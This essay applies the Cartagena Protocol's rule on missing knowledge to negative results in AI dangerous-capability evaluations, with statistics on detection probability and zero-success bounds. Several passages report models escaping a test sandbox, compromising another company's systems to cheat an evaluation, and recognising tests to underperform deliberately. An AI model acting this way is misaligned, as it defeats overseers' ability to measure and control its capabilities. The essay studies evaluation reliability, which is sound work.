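# Reading negative results in dangerous-capability evaluations by the Cartagena Protocol's rule on missing knowledge

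## The Protocol's rule and the reports to which it might apply

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is an international treaty on trade in living modified organisms, which it defines as living organisms with a new combination of genetic material made by modern biotechnology. Governments adopted it in January 2000, and it came into force in September 2003. The fourth paragraph of Annex III, its annex on risk assessment, gives a short rule on how to interpret a lack of scientific knowledge or consensus.

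AI developers face a similar problem in interpreting test results. Before they release a model, they run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do, or help someone do, a specified and seriously harmful task, such as making a biological weapon. The result is often negative, meaning that the testers did not find the capability or found no significant effect. Readers disagree about how much safety they may infer from a negative result, and the Annex III rule is one possible way to settle this. No known AI law or company safety framework adopts the rule, so anyone who applies it to AI is arguing by analogy.

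### The treaty and its fourth paragraph

The Protocol grew out of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 United Nations environmental treaty whose parties agreed to consider separate rules for modified organisms. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Resumed Session of the Extraordinary Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2000), delegates met in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999 to finish the text but could not agree, chiefly over trade and the treatment of commodities. They suspended the meeting, kept the city's name for the treaty, and adopted it in Montreal in the early hours of 29 January 2000. In the last week of talks they were still discussing the precautionary principle, which the adopted text incorporates. The principle holds that governments may act against a serious threat before the science is certain.

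The Protocol's central procedure is advance informed agreement, under which a country decides whether to admit a living modified organism before the first shipment arrives. If the importer intends to introduce the organism into the environment, as with seed for planting, Article 15 requires the country to base its decision on a scientifically sound risk assessment. Annex III sets out the method, which the treaty's secretariat summarises in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk Assessment*. The assessor identifies new characteristics of the organism that might harm biological diversity, taking human health into account. The assessor then estimates how likely the harm is, given the exposure of the receiving environment, and how bad it would be. The assessor uses these estimates to judge the overall risk and recommends whether it is acceptable or manageable. If the level of risk remains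 uncertain, the authorities may ask for more information on the specific concern, take steps to manage the risk, or monitor the organism after its release.

Paragraph 4 is one of the general principles that precede these steps. In it, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Annex III. Risk Assessment* states that assessors should not "necessarily" take a lack of "scientific knowledge or scientific consensus" to indicate "a particular level of risk", an absence of risk, or an acceptable risk. The word "necessarily" leaves assessors free to draw one of these conclusions if they have other grounds for it. "A particular level of risk" includes high levels as well as low ones, so the paragraph does not support treating a gap in knowledge as proof of danger.

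Another of the annex's principles, which has a close parallel in AI testing, is that assessors have to consider a modified organism's risks in the context of the risks its unmodified parent already poses.

### How developers and others test for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation should measure the additional risk that a model creates compared with the tools an actor already has, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Researchers call the underlying quantity uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with their existing tools. This kind of evaluation differs from a test of whether a model behaves as its makers intended.

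Developers run most of these tests themselves, but independent evaluators and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models. The schedule can be tight. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the evaluators got access to OpenAI's new flagship model on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted their final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio tested several versions, including an unreleased one without biological safeguards. Such a version matters because testers can learn little from a refusal about whether the model could have done the task.

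The reports deal mainly with biology and chemistry, cyber attack, and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers all three. A system card is a developer's technical report on how it built, tested and deployed a model. OpenAI compares its models with capability thresholds, called High and Critical, which are levels of a dangerous capability at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI rated Astra as High and Sol below High. A single card can therefore contain both positive and negative findings, and a rating of High in biology is also a negative finding about the Critical threshold.

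The cheapest test is a set of questions with known answers. Human experts averaged 0.221 on one such test, the Virology Capabilities Test. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are two versions of one model with different safeguards.

Agent tasks are longer, and the model works through many steps with software tools. Anthropic ran one with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics in which the model received measurements on a set of RNA sequences, then had to predict the scores of others and design new sequences that would score highly. It had two hours of tool use and eight attempts, and Dyno graded the work against that of 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Developers keep adding such tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*,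 describes one in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 results that academics had not yet shared publicly, and another in which it carries out part of a simulated laboratory workflow.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and then rate what they got. Anthropic's experts rated uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give).

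Trials with human participants come closest to measuring uplift directly, because some people get the model and others do not. CSIS reports one study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Writing a feasible protocol does not show that someone can carry it out. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, researchers found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on whether people completed a multistage procedure.

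These reports inform decisions about release. A developer that finds its model over a threshold is supposed to strengthen the safeguards, restrict access, or hold the model back. Inconclusive evidence can also count in that decision. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", a conclusion about the limits of its own knowledge.

### A negative finding on the page

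Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, contains an example of the opposite conclusion. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns significant help to people with basic technical training in making known weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached it, while conceding that it is hard to be fully confident either way. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold".

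That sentence does not rest on a list of failed tests. The model matched the top human performers in the RNA task, and it beat the benchmark Anthropic had set in advance in a second task, predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble properly. It did badly on a test of designing DNA fragments that would evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, meeting all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens. But that test belongs to CB-1, and Anthropic doubts that its scores track real-world success and plans to drop it.

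The negative finding rests mainly on human-intensive evaluations. Biology experts who red-teamed the model gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, and no expert in Anthropic's tests has yet rated any model as equal to a world-leading specialist. Reviewers found that the model rarely produced new ideas, accepted weak framings, and made errors that only an expert would catch. MCNAIR remarked on this dependence on human-intensive work in its outside review of the finding.

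One of the human exercises partly points the other way. Five biologists with doctorates, two of them plant pathologists and three general microbiologists, were each paired with a specialist in language models and given 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plant pathologists' plans from the microbiologists', and the best microbiologist's team beat one plant pathologist's team on every measure. Anthropic accepted the organisers' reading that the microbiologists had largely overcome the gap in expertise in this scenario, though the plant pathologists kept a modest edge. This complicates a negative finding on a threshold defined by the replacement of scarce experts, although planning a crop defence is much less than developing a weapon from start to finish.

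Anthropic stated several doubts of its own. The red-teamers mostly used an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed. That version sometimes refused or underperformed, and Anthropic suspects that its weaknesses were more pronounced than the released model's. Anthropic also said that elicitation, the work of drawing the greatest possible scientific help out of a model, is difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers. A negative result depends heavily on how well the testers do this work. Anthropic held to its finding "with some uncertainty" and restricted access to some biological capabilities anyway.

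Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, again reports that the model fell short of CB-2. On cyber attack, it reports "no indication" that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. That is a weaker claim than "does not cross", because even testers who had hardly looked could truthfully make it.

By November the company had reached the same CB-2 conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the model's card, agreed with the decision but asked what score would have led to a different one, and doubted that the method would detect a model that did cross the threshold. He rejected the negative finding on AI research outright. Anthropic's test in that area includes whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, and he pointed to an estimate by METR, an outside evaluator, that AI was already speeding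 up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Paragraph 4 mentions a lack of consensus as well as a lack of knowledge, and this dispute is a fair example of the first.

### Why the rule and the reports meet

Testers can show that a model has a capability far more easily than they can show that it lacks one. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's preliminary account as relayed by CSIS, models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. They then compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. This incident was enough to show, without statistics, that the models could carry out an intrusion in several steps.

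A failure may mean that the model lacks the skill, but it does not prove this. The testers may have prompted the model poorly or given it too little time, the task may have been a bad stand-in for the real act, or the model may have recognised the test and held back.

Researchers have made this point in two broad statements. More than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and members of Chinese and British institutes, met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), states that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". Its example is a system that gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after the system's release. The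 statement is now more than a year and a half old, and it is a judgement about the state of the field, not a measured error rate. It also does not imply that a negative result is no evidence of safety, since such a result can make a capability seem less likely without ruling it out.

The second statement, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), has a wider mandate. It drew on more than 100 experts, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel. It concluded that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, adds that in 2025 several developers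 released models with heightened safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

The Protocol does not apply to AI. Annex III covers only the effects of living modified organisms on biological diversity and human health. The institutions also differ. A government decides whether to admit a modified seed, while an AI developer commonly tests its own model, judges the result and sells the product. But assessors in both fields have to advise on a release before it happens, using tests that cannot fully reproduce real-world conditions, and others have to rely on their advice.

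The main weakness of the comparison is that paragraph 4 of Annex III concerns a lack of knowledge, while a negative result provides some. How much it provides depends on how likely the test was to find the capability if the model had it. A developer that searched hard and found nothing knows more than one that never looked, and a reading of the rule that treated the two alike would be useless to anyone who has to judge their reports.

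## What the rule forbids and what it permits

A negative result supplies some knowledge, so paragraph 4 applies to an AI report only where the testers still do not know something, such as whether their test would have caught the capability if the model had it. If everyone agreed that a test was certain to catch it, paragraph 4 would not apply.

IUCN, the International Union for Conservation of Nature, described the relevant gaps in knowledge in its 2003 explanatory guide to the Protocol. An ecological problem may have too many variables to predict easily, or virtually at all. Data may be missing and sometimes impossible to obtain. Even after assessors have identified the research they need, their assessment may remain inconclusive. AI testers also need some data that nobody can obtain, since the most direct test of a weapons capability would be to let someone build the weapon.

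### The wording

The word "necessarily" means that the rule forbids only automatic inferences from missing knowledge. Suppose nobody has studied whether a modified maize harms a particular butterfly. An assessor would break the rule by concluding from this alone that the maize is harmless, but could still call it harmless on other grounds, such as that the modification only changes the colour of the kernels. Similarly, a developer that trained a small model only on chess games could reasonably say, without running any virology test, that the model will not help anyone make a virus.

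The rule applies equally to presuming a high risk because knowledge is missing. *Risk Assessment and Precaution in the Biosafety Protocol* (Hill, Johnston and Sendashonga, 2004) describes a widely publicised laboratory study which found that high doses of the insecticidal toxins in some modified maize were toxic to monarch butterflies. A later risk assessment concluded that the risk in the field was probably not significant, because butterflies there met much lower doses. Until then, scientists knew of the hazard but not the exposure. An assessor who had assumed the worst and reported that assumption as a finding would have been wrong.

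A reader would make a similar mistake by taking OpenAI's August announcement about critical cyber capabilities as a report that the company had found them. The reader may think the company should act as if the capabilities exist, but that is a judgement about how much risk to run.

The drafters added "an acceptable risk" after "an absence of risk". Without those words, an assessor could admit that a risk of unknown size exists and then call it acceptable because nobody has shown it to be large. Acceptability depends on values as well as evidence. IUCN reads the paragraph as recognising that, where knowledge or consensus is lacking, countries may legitimately differ on what risk to accept.

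Paragraph 4 governs only how assessors interpret a gap in knowledge. A government can admit or refuse an organism about which little is known without contradicting the paragraph, as long as its assessors did not present the gap as a finding.

### What an importing state may do

The power to decide comes from other provisions. Under Article 10, a state that receives notice of a first shipment of organisms for release into its environment has 270 days to respond. It can approve the import with or without conditions, prohibit it, ask for more information, or extend the deadline. It must give reasons unless it consents unconditionally.

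Under Article 10(6), a lack of sufficient scientific information about the extent of the possible harm "shall not prevent" the importing state from taking a decision, as appropriate, to avoid or minimise that harm. Article 11(8) has almost the same wording for organisms intended for food, feed or processing. Hill and colleagues stress that these articles give the state a right to take precautions but do not oblige it to. One state may therefore refuse a seed that another plants on the same incomplete evidence.

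Article 10 also prevents exporters from treating silence as consent. *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a 2003 record of the negotiations by the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, describes a United States proposal to treat importers as having agreed if they did not reply within a fixed period. Many developing countries objected that they lacked the capacity to assess every notification in time. The final text reflects their objection, so an unfinished assessment does not count as a favourable one when the deadline passes.

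Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, is the best-known statement of precaution in environmental law. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, it does not allow states to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. Article 10(6) has no threshold of seriousness and no test of cost-effectiveness. It also protects a state that has chosen to act, whereas Principle 15 removes an excuse for delay.

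Some legal scholars want a stronger rule for AI. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that precaution is a general principle of international law, and that states therefore have a duty, under the human right to life, to regulate against possible human extinction by AI. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI poses such a threat. The Protocol's rule would not impose that duty. Paragraph 4 would stop an assessor from taking the lack of consensus to indicate no risk or any particular level of risk, and Article 10(6) would leave each state free to decide whether to act.

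### How the negotiators reached these words

The Miami Group, a bloc of crop-exporting countries made up of Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Uruguay and the United States, tried to remove the provision that became Article 10(6). On 26 January 2000, three days before governments adopted the treaty, its representative argued that the provision was superfluous and that its wording differed from Principle 15. Hill and colleagues explain that these countries worried governments might invoke precaution arbitrarily, without sound science, and distort trade. The other governments could not understand why anyone would resist rules that allowed a prudent approach to a new technology. According to the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the European Union and the Compromise Group, a bloc that included Japan, Norway and Switzerland, asked for better wording. The Central and Eastern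 European countries and most developing countries could accept the draft as it stood. Delegates reached a compromise on 28 January.

Before the compromise, the draft would have protected an importing state that prohibited an import because of a lack of full scientific certainty "or of scientific consensus". The final article lets the state take any appropriate decision, which can be milder than a ban, but the uncertainty has to come from insufficient information and knowledge. Only paragraph 4 still refers to consensus. Assessors must therefore be careful with a dispute among experts as well as with missing data, even though Article 10(6) mentions only the data.

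Negotiators agreed on paragraph 4 itself more easily. A 1998 draft of the annex named the precautionary approach as a guiding principle of risk assessment, in square brackets because delegates had not agreed on it. The draft already contained language on uncertainty about the level of risk where knowledge or consensus was lacking. By the end of the working group's meeting in Cartagena in February 1999, the explicit mention of precaution was gone, and the Secretariat's record describes what remained as an "implicit reference". The working group provisionally adopted the annex, and lawyers made only minor editorial changes in January 2000.

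Delegates who could not agree to name the principle still seem to have agreed on how assessors should treat a gap in knowledge. This does not prove that they all understood the paragraph in the same way, because countries traded concessions across many of the Protocol's articles, and a delegation might have accepted a sentence in an annex to win something elsewhere.

### False negatives, and whose job precaution is

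Hill and colleagues give a statistical reason for paragraph 4. Two of the three, Hill and Sendashonga, worked at the treaty's secretariat, but all wrote in their own names. Scientists conventionally assume that two things are unrelated until they have convincing evidence otherwise. In ecology such evidence is hard to get, because many other factors obscure the effect of a modified organism. A study may then have low statistical power, meaning a small chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, and researchers will often miss real harm. Hill and colleagues call the possible consequences of such errors "part of the basis" for the paragraph.

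They do not conclude that assessors should lean towards finding harm. A false positive can also do damage, for instance by preventing a useful crop from being planted, and they count both false positives and false negatives among the reasons for paragraph 4. This is an interpretation by well-placed officials, not a documented motive, since the Secretariat's history of the annex mentions no debate about false negatives. It is still the strongest link between paragraph 4 and AI evaluation, because on this reading the paragraph is partly about studies that looked for harm and did not find it, not only about questions that nobody has studied.

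Hill and colleagues also separate the role of risk assessors from that of decision makers. Assessors describe the risk and its uncertainties. Precaution is an attitude of decision makers, and it reflects how much risk they or those they represent are willing to bear. In practice the roles overlap because decision makers ask scientists what to do, but under Annex III, assessors give only a recommendation on whether a risk is acceptable.

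IUCN's guide, by contrast, advises assessors to take the precautionary approach into account when they estimate the overall risk, and to highlight areas where knowledge is lacking. Highlighting gaps is consistent with Hill and colleagues' view, but building precaution into the estimate is harder to reconcile with paragraph 4. An assessor who raises the estimate because there is little data has interpreted a lack of knowledge as a particular level of risk. It is cleaner to report the estimate and the gap separately, and let the decision maker add the caution.

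An AI developer usually both assesses a model's risks and decides what to restrict, so its report can easily fail to separate the two. Anthropic separated them in its card for Mythos 5.1. It found that the model did not cross the threshold for new biological weapons, but it restricted some biological capabilities anyway. Someone who disagrees with the finding can challenge it without disputing the restriction.

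### The guidance that the parties did not endorse

The Protocol's parties tried to turn Annex III into practical instructions. *When Policy Meets Practice* (Hokanson 2019) recounts the effort and criticizes the result. A first expert group met in Rome in 2005 and concluded that general guidance was not a priority because plenty already existed. In 2008 the parties nevertheless set up a new group and an online forum to write a "roadmap" for risk assessors. Over the next eight years the group drafted, tested and revised the roadmap, which grew to include sections on modified trees, modified mosquitoes and crops with several added traits.

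In December 2016 the parties decided only to "take note of" the guidance, without endorsing it or even "welcoming" or "acknowledging" it. Opponents complained that they had too little time to review the last version, that it went beyond Annex III, and that it did not reflect the experience of countries that had assessed real organisms. Hokanson largely agrees. She argues that the experts merged irreconcilable opinions about what assessors should do, when they could have described what experienced assessors did. Several of the experts came from countries that had approved no modified crops for cultivation.

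Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports strict biosafety rules, gave a different account of the same meeting. It said that risk assessment was the most divisive issue, and that many developed countries, along with some developing countries with biotechnology and trade interests, opposed the developing countries that had asked for help.

The argument has since moved to narrower topics. In October 2024 the parties called for another expert group and asked it to list the priority topics, "if any", on which assessors might need more guidance (Convention on Biological Diversity, text of the decision). Lim (2025), in *Discussions on risk assessment of living modified organisms stuck in a loop*, reported for Third World Network that the group found seven topics that met the parties' criteria. The group proposed full guidance on four, including modified fish and algae, and shorter technical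 notes on the other three.

When delegates discussed the list in Panama City in October 2025, many countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Europe supported new guidance, but New Zealand, Brazil and Panama did not. Brazil feared that more guidance documents would create trade barriers. Several African countries wanted the effort to go into training instead. The Convention on Biological Diversity's draft decision for the 2026 meeting provided for at most two new documents, both voluntary, and that text was still in square brackets.

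The parties met again in Yerevan in October 2026. *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026) lists risk assessment of living modified organisms among the subjects of decisions negotiated there, but does not give the terms of those decisions.

These disputes concerned much more than paragraph 4, so we can learn little from them about how governments read it. But they limit what AI evaluators can take from the Protocol. The parties agreed on a principle but could not agree to endorse the general instructions they tried to write for applying the annex.

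### Three readings for AI reports

Anyone who applies paragraph 4 to a negative AI result has to decide how much the result should count. On a strong reading, it counts for nothing. On a moderate reading, how much it counts depends on what the test could have detected. On a weak reading, the paragraph is only a reminder to report writers to state their uncertainty.

The case for the strong reading starts with how little is known about the test. If nobody has measured how often a test catches a capability that is present, the rate could be 90% or 5%, and a reader has no basis for choosing between them. The model may also have detected the test and deliberately performed below its ability. Developers also hope to sell the models they test. If readers give credit for negative results, the easiest way for developers to earn it is to run a weak test, and giving no credit removes that incentive.

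But the strong reading cannot be what paragraph 4 means, because it leaves out the word "necessarily". It is also illogical. If success on the test would rightly have made readers more worried, failure must make them less worried, if only slightly. This is true even if the model deliberately underperforms. As long as models without the capability always fail the test, a capable model cannot be more likely to fail than they are. At worst the result is uninformative, which happens only if a capable model would also always fail.

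A practical objection to the strong reading is that experts' failure to get dangerous help from a model could never count as evidence against a dangerous capability, however many experts tried and however long they worked. Hill and colleagues answered a similar demand in biosafety. They wrote that if precaution means refusing every import until it is completely certain to do no harm, there is no point in assessing the risk, because complete certainty is generally impossible and the answer is fixed in advance. They considered this view neither reasonable nor appropriate under the Protocol, since it would make many of the treaty's provisions on decisions irrelevant.

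A defender of the strong reading can fairly reply that it would not prevent every release, because developers have other ways to make a release safe, such as restricting who uses the model, blocking dangerous requests, or watching for misuse. But the reading still fails as a way of interpreting evidence, because it would require the same safeguards for a model that had failed every test in expert hands as for one that nobody had examined. It would also give developers little reason to pay for a demanding test, since a poor one, or none, would leave them in the same position.

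The weak reading is the more modest one. Paragraph 4 is one sentence among the annex's general principles, its verb is "should", and it contains no scale for weighing evidence. Governments that could not endorse even voluntary guidance are unlikely to have silently agreed on such a scale. The commentaries also support this reading. Hill and colleagues want assessors to describe scientific uncertainty fully, so that decision makers are as well informed as possible, and IUCN says that each assessment should contain enough information for others to repeat its stages independently. Under this reading, an AI developer would still have to disclose which version of the model it tested, what tools and how much time the testers had, and how often the model refused.

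The weak reading does not limit what a developer may conclude. A developer could run a poor test, list its faults honestly, and still announce that the model is below the threshold. The Protocol addresses that inference by stating that a gap in knowledge should not necessarily be "interpreted as" an absence of risk. Disclosing the gap does not justify a conclusion that rests on it.

The moderate reading keeps both halves of the rule. Suppose that 20 of 100 comparable models have a dangerous capability, and that a test exposes it in half of those 20 and never raises a false alarm. Ninety models then get a negative result, and ten of them have the capability. A reader who initially gave any one model a 20% chance of having the capability should lower that to 11% after a negative result. If the test exposes 19 of the 20, only one of the 81 models with negative results has the capability, and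 the chance falls to about 1%. If it exposes none, the chance stays at 20%. "No capability found" would be a true report of a negative result in all three cases, but the result would justify very different degrees of confidence that the model lacks the capability.

This reading also fits the reason that Hill and colleagues gave for the paragraph. A negative result provides little reassurance if the study had little chance of finding harm, and more if the study was better. Developers therefore gain something by testing harder, and critics cannot dismiss a good test just because it was imperfect. But the reading goes beyond the Protocol's text, which does not tell assessors to weigh a negative result in proportion to what the study could have found. Anyone who wants AI evaluators to do this must defend it on its merits.

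The strong reading starts from a real difficulty, which is that evaluators often do not know how likely their test was to find the capability. This is also a lack of knowledge, so paragraph 4 can apply to it. A reader should not assume that the chance was high because the testers were competent, or that it was zero because they did not measure it. A report can give the conclusion for several plausible values of that chance. If the model can be judged below the threshold only by assuming that the test was 95% likely to find the capability, the developer needs evidence for that assumption.

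## How much a test with no successes shows

On the moderate reading, how much a negative result shows depends on the test's detection probability, s, which is the chance that the test finds the capability if the model has it.

A negative result multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the capability is present divided by its probability if the capability is absent. A capable model fails the test with probability 1 − s. If a model without the capability never passes, it fails with probability 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 − s.

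A negative result is stronger evidence that a capability is absent when the test would have been more likely to find it. Suppose again that a reader starts from a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). If s is 0.9, a negative result multiplies the odds by 0.1, and the chance falls to 2.4%. If s is 0.3, it multiplies them by 0.7, and the chance falls only to 14.9%.

A negative result is weaker evidence if models without the capability sometimes pass, for instance when a grader accepts a plausible but useless protocol. The likelihood ratio is then (1 − s)/(1 − f), where f is the rate of false alarms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two invented red-teaming procedures that each succeed against 90% of models with an elevated risk. The first also succeeds against 10% of acceptable models, and the second against 85%. The reader's 20% probability drops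 to 2.7% if the first procedure fails, but only to 14.3% if the second does. Kaur therefore considers the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce harmful output, the wrong measure of a red-teaming method.

The conclusion also depends on the starting chance, which evaluators cannot get from the test. With a detection probability s of 0.9, a starting chance of 5% falls to 0.5%, but one of 50% falls only to 9%. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), discussing a template for arguing that a system is not capable enough to be unacceptably unsafe, thinks that confidence in such an argument should decrease as test results approach the thresholds. A developer whose previous model nearly reached a threshold has little reason to start from 5%. To get from 50% down to 1%, it would need a test with an s of 0.99.

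Several negative results lower the odds that a model is capable further than one does, but evaluators can multiply the tests' likelihood ratios only if the tests would miss a capable model for unrelated reasons. If two tests each catch half of all capable models and their misses are unrelated, together they miss a quarter. If both tests miss the same models, perhaps because those models recognise a test and underperform, the second test adds nothing and half are still missed.

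### Absence of evidence

"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is a familiar slogan among scientists. It resembles the strong reading of paragraph 4, under which a negative result provides no evidence. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan in a 2009 paper, using fossils as his main example. He asked whether failing to find a fossil intermediate in form between two species is evidence that they do not share an ancestor, if finding one is evidence that they do.

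Sober applied the law of likelihood, which holds that an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. If finding an intermediate fossil is more probable when two species have a common ancestor than when they don't, then finding none is more probable when they don't. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false if taken literally. Sober suggested it means that a failure to find evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence.

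*Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens, 2008), a comment on Sober's paper, proposes instead that absence of evidence is usually not objective evidence, meaning evidence whose strength investigators can agree on. Nobody can find the fossil of a form that never existed, so a find settles the matter even if people disagree about how likely it was. The weight of a failure depends on how easily an expedition could miss a fossil of a form that did exist, which depends on how the animals lived, how their remains fossilised and where the expedition dug. Scientists disagree about all of these, so although they agree on which hypothesis the failure favours, they disagree on how strongly it does. Strevens calls agreement on the direction "worthless" without agreement on the strength, because nobody can then say whether the form probably never existed or the expedition did not look hard enough.

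AI evaluators are in much the same position. A verified success proves the capability whatever s is. After a failure, a reader who believes that s is 0.9 and one who believes that it is 0.3 will reach quite different conclusions about whether the model has the capability, and without a measurement neither can show that the other is wrong. This is the kind of lack of consensus that paragraph 4 mentions.

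Strevens goes too far, though, if investigators agree on a minimum value for s. If they all accept that s is at least 0.3, then anyone who starts from 20% must end at 14.9% or less. Unlike fossil hunters, evaluators can also estimate s with a positive control, a model already known to have the capability.

Strevens also sets aside the expedition whose truck breaks down on the way, because it has no result to interpret. Evaluators should likewise not count attempts that ended because the software crashed.

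Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, disputes the whole probabilistic account. Researchers who study the distant past rarely have a high expectation of finding evidence, yet they treat its absence as meaningful. Brewer defends this practice on pragmatic grounds, because it helps them investigate related hypotheses. A negative AI result can likewise lead testers to ask whether the model lacked some knowledge or gave up early. But this justifies further research more than it justifies releasing the model, because a developer deciding on release needs some idea of how probable the capability still is.

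### The success rates that remain possible

Language models can respond differently to the same prompt, so a model may succeed at a task once in 50 attempts, or once in 5,000. For such tasks, readers need to know which success rates the test has not ruled out.

If a model succeeds at a rate p, it fails n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the rate at which this probability equals 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At this confidence level, 10 failures with no successes are consistent with success rates of up to 26%, 50 failures with rates of up to 5.8%, and 520 failures with rates of up to 0.57%.

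Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derived the formula for small drug trials and used it to plan them. Initial doses of the cancer drug cisplatin can cause permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If researchers add a protective treatment and none of seven patients loses hearing, they can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. They would need nine patients for 95% confidence. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from such limited data that a treatment is harmless.

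For more than about 30 trials, a simpler formula, the rule of three, is accurate enough. It puts the bound at roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to doctors because surgeons were claiming complication rates of zero for new keyhole operations. The usual approximate methods for confidence intervals do not work when there are no events, as *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) points out. The standard textbook formula would give an interval from zero to zero, as if the true rate were certain to be zero.

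The bound assumes that testers notice every success. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who see a report of zero events to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part, and for how long. If graders recognise only half of a model's successes, 520 apparent failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1.1%, twice the nominal bound.

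An upper bound is also not an estimate of the actual success rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using upper bounds to be conservative may backfire in later calculations and decisions. They prefer to start from all the available information and report the full range of uncertainty that results. If one model fails all 50 of its trials and another fails all 5,000, their upper bounds are 5.8% and 0.06%. Treating these as actual success rates would make the first model seem nearly 100 times as capable, although neither has ever succeeded. That would err toward alarm and break the Annex III rule, because it treats a shortage of trials as a particular level of risk.

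Even a correct bound may give little reassurance, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If the success rate is 0.5%, which 520 failures do not rule out, an attacker who tries 200 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. More generally, at the highest success rate that n failures do not rule out, another n attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A test with no successes therefore gives little reassurance about an attacker who can make as many attempts as the testers did.

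A success rate of 0.5% is more worrying when an attacker can easily tell which answers work. Someone who asks a model for a way into a computer system can run each answer and see whether it works. But someone with 200 protocols for growing a virus, one of them correct, would need a laboratory and a lot of time to find out which.

### Testing against a threshold

A developer that has set a maximum acceptable success rate can turn the bound into a formal test. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes such a test. The developer assumes that the rate is at or above the threshold and concludes that it is lower only if the data contradict this assumption strongly enough. With a threshold of 1% and 95% confidence, a model would have to fail 299 trials in a row for the developer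 to reach that conclusion. The test reverses the usual scientific assumption of no effect, which Hill and colleagues described in biosafety. Equivalence tests apply the same reversal to comparisons between groups.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings had too little statistical power for the thresholds that their policy claims implied. These evaluations were too small to support the conclusions people drew from them, even if the models were below the thresholds.

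Requiring no successes also fails some safe models. A model with a true success rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials. Testers can reduce this problem by running more trials and allowing one success. With 473 trials, a model at the 1% threshold still has just under a 5% chance of passing, and the model with a rate of 0.1% passes 92% of the time.

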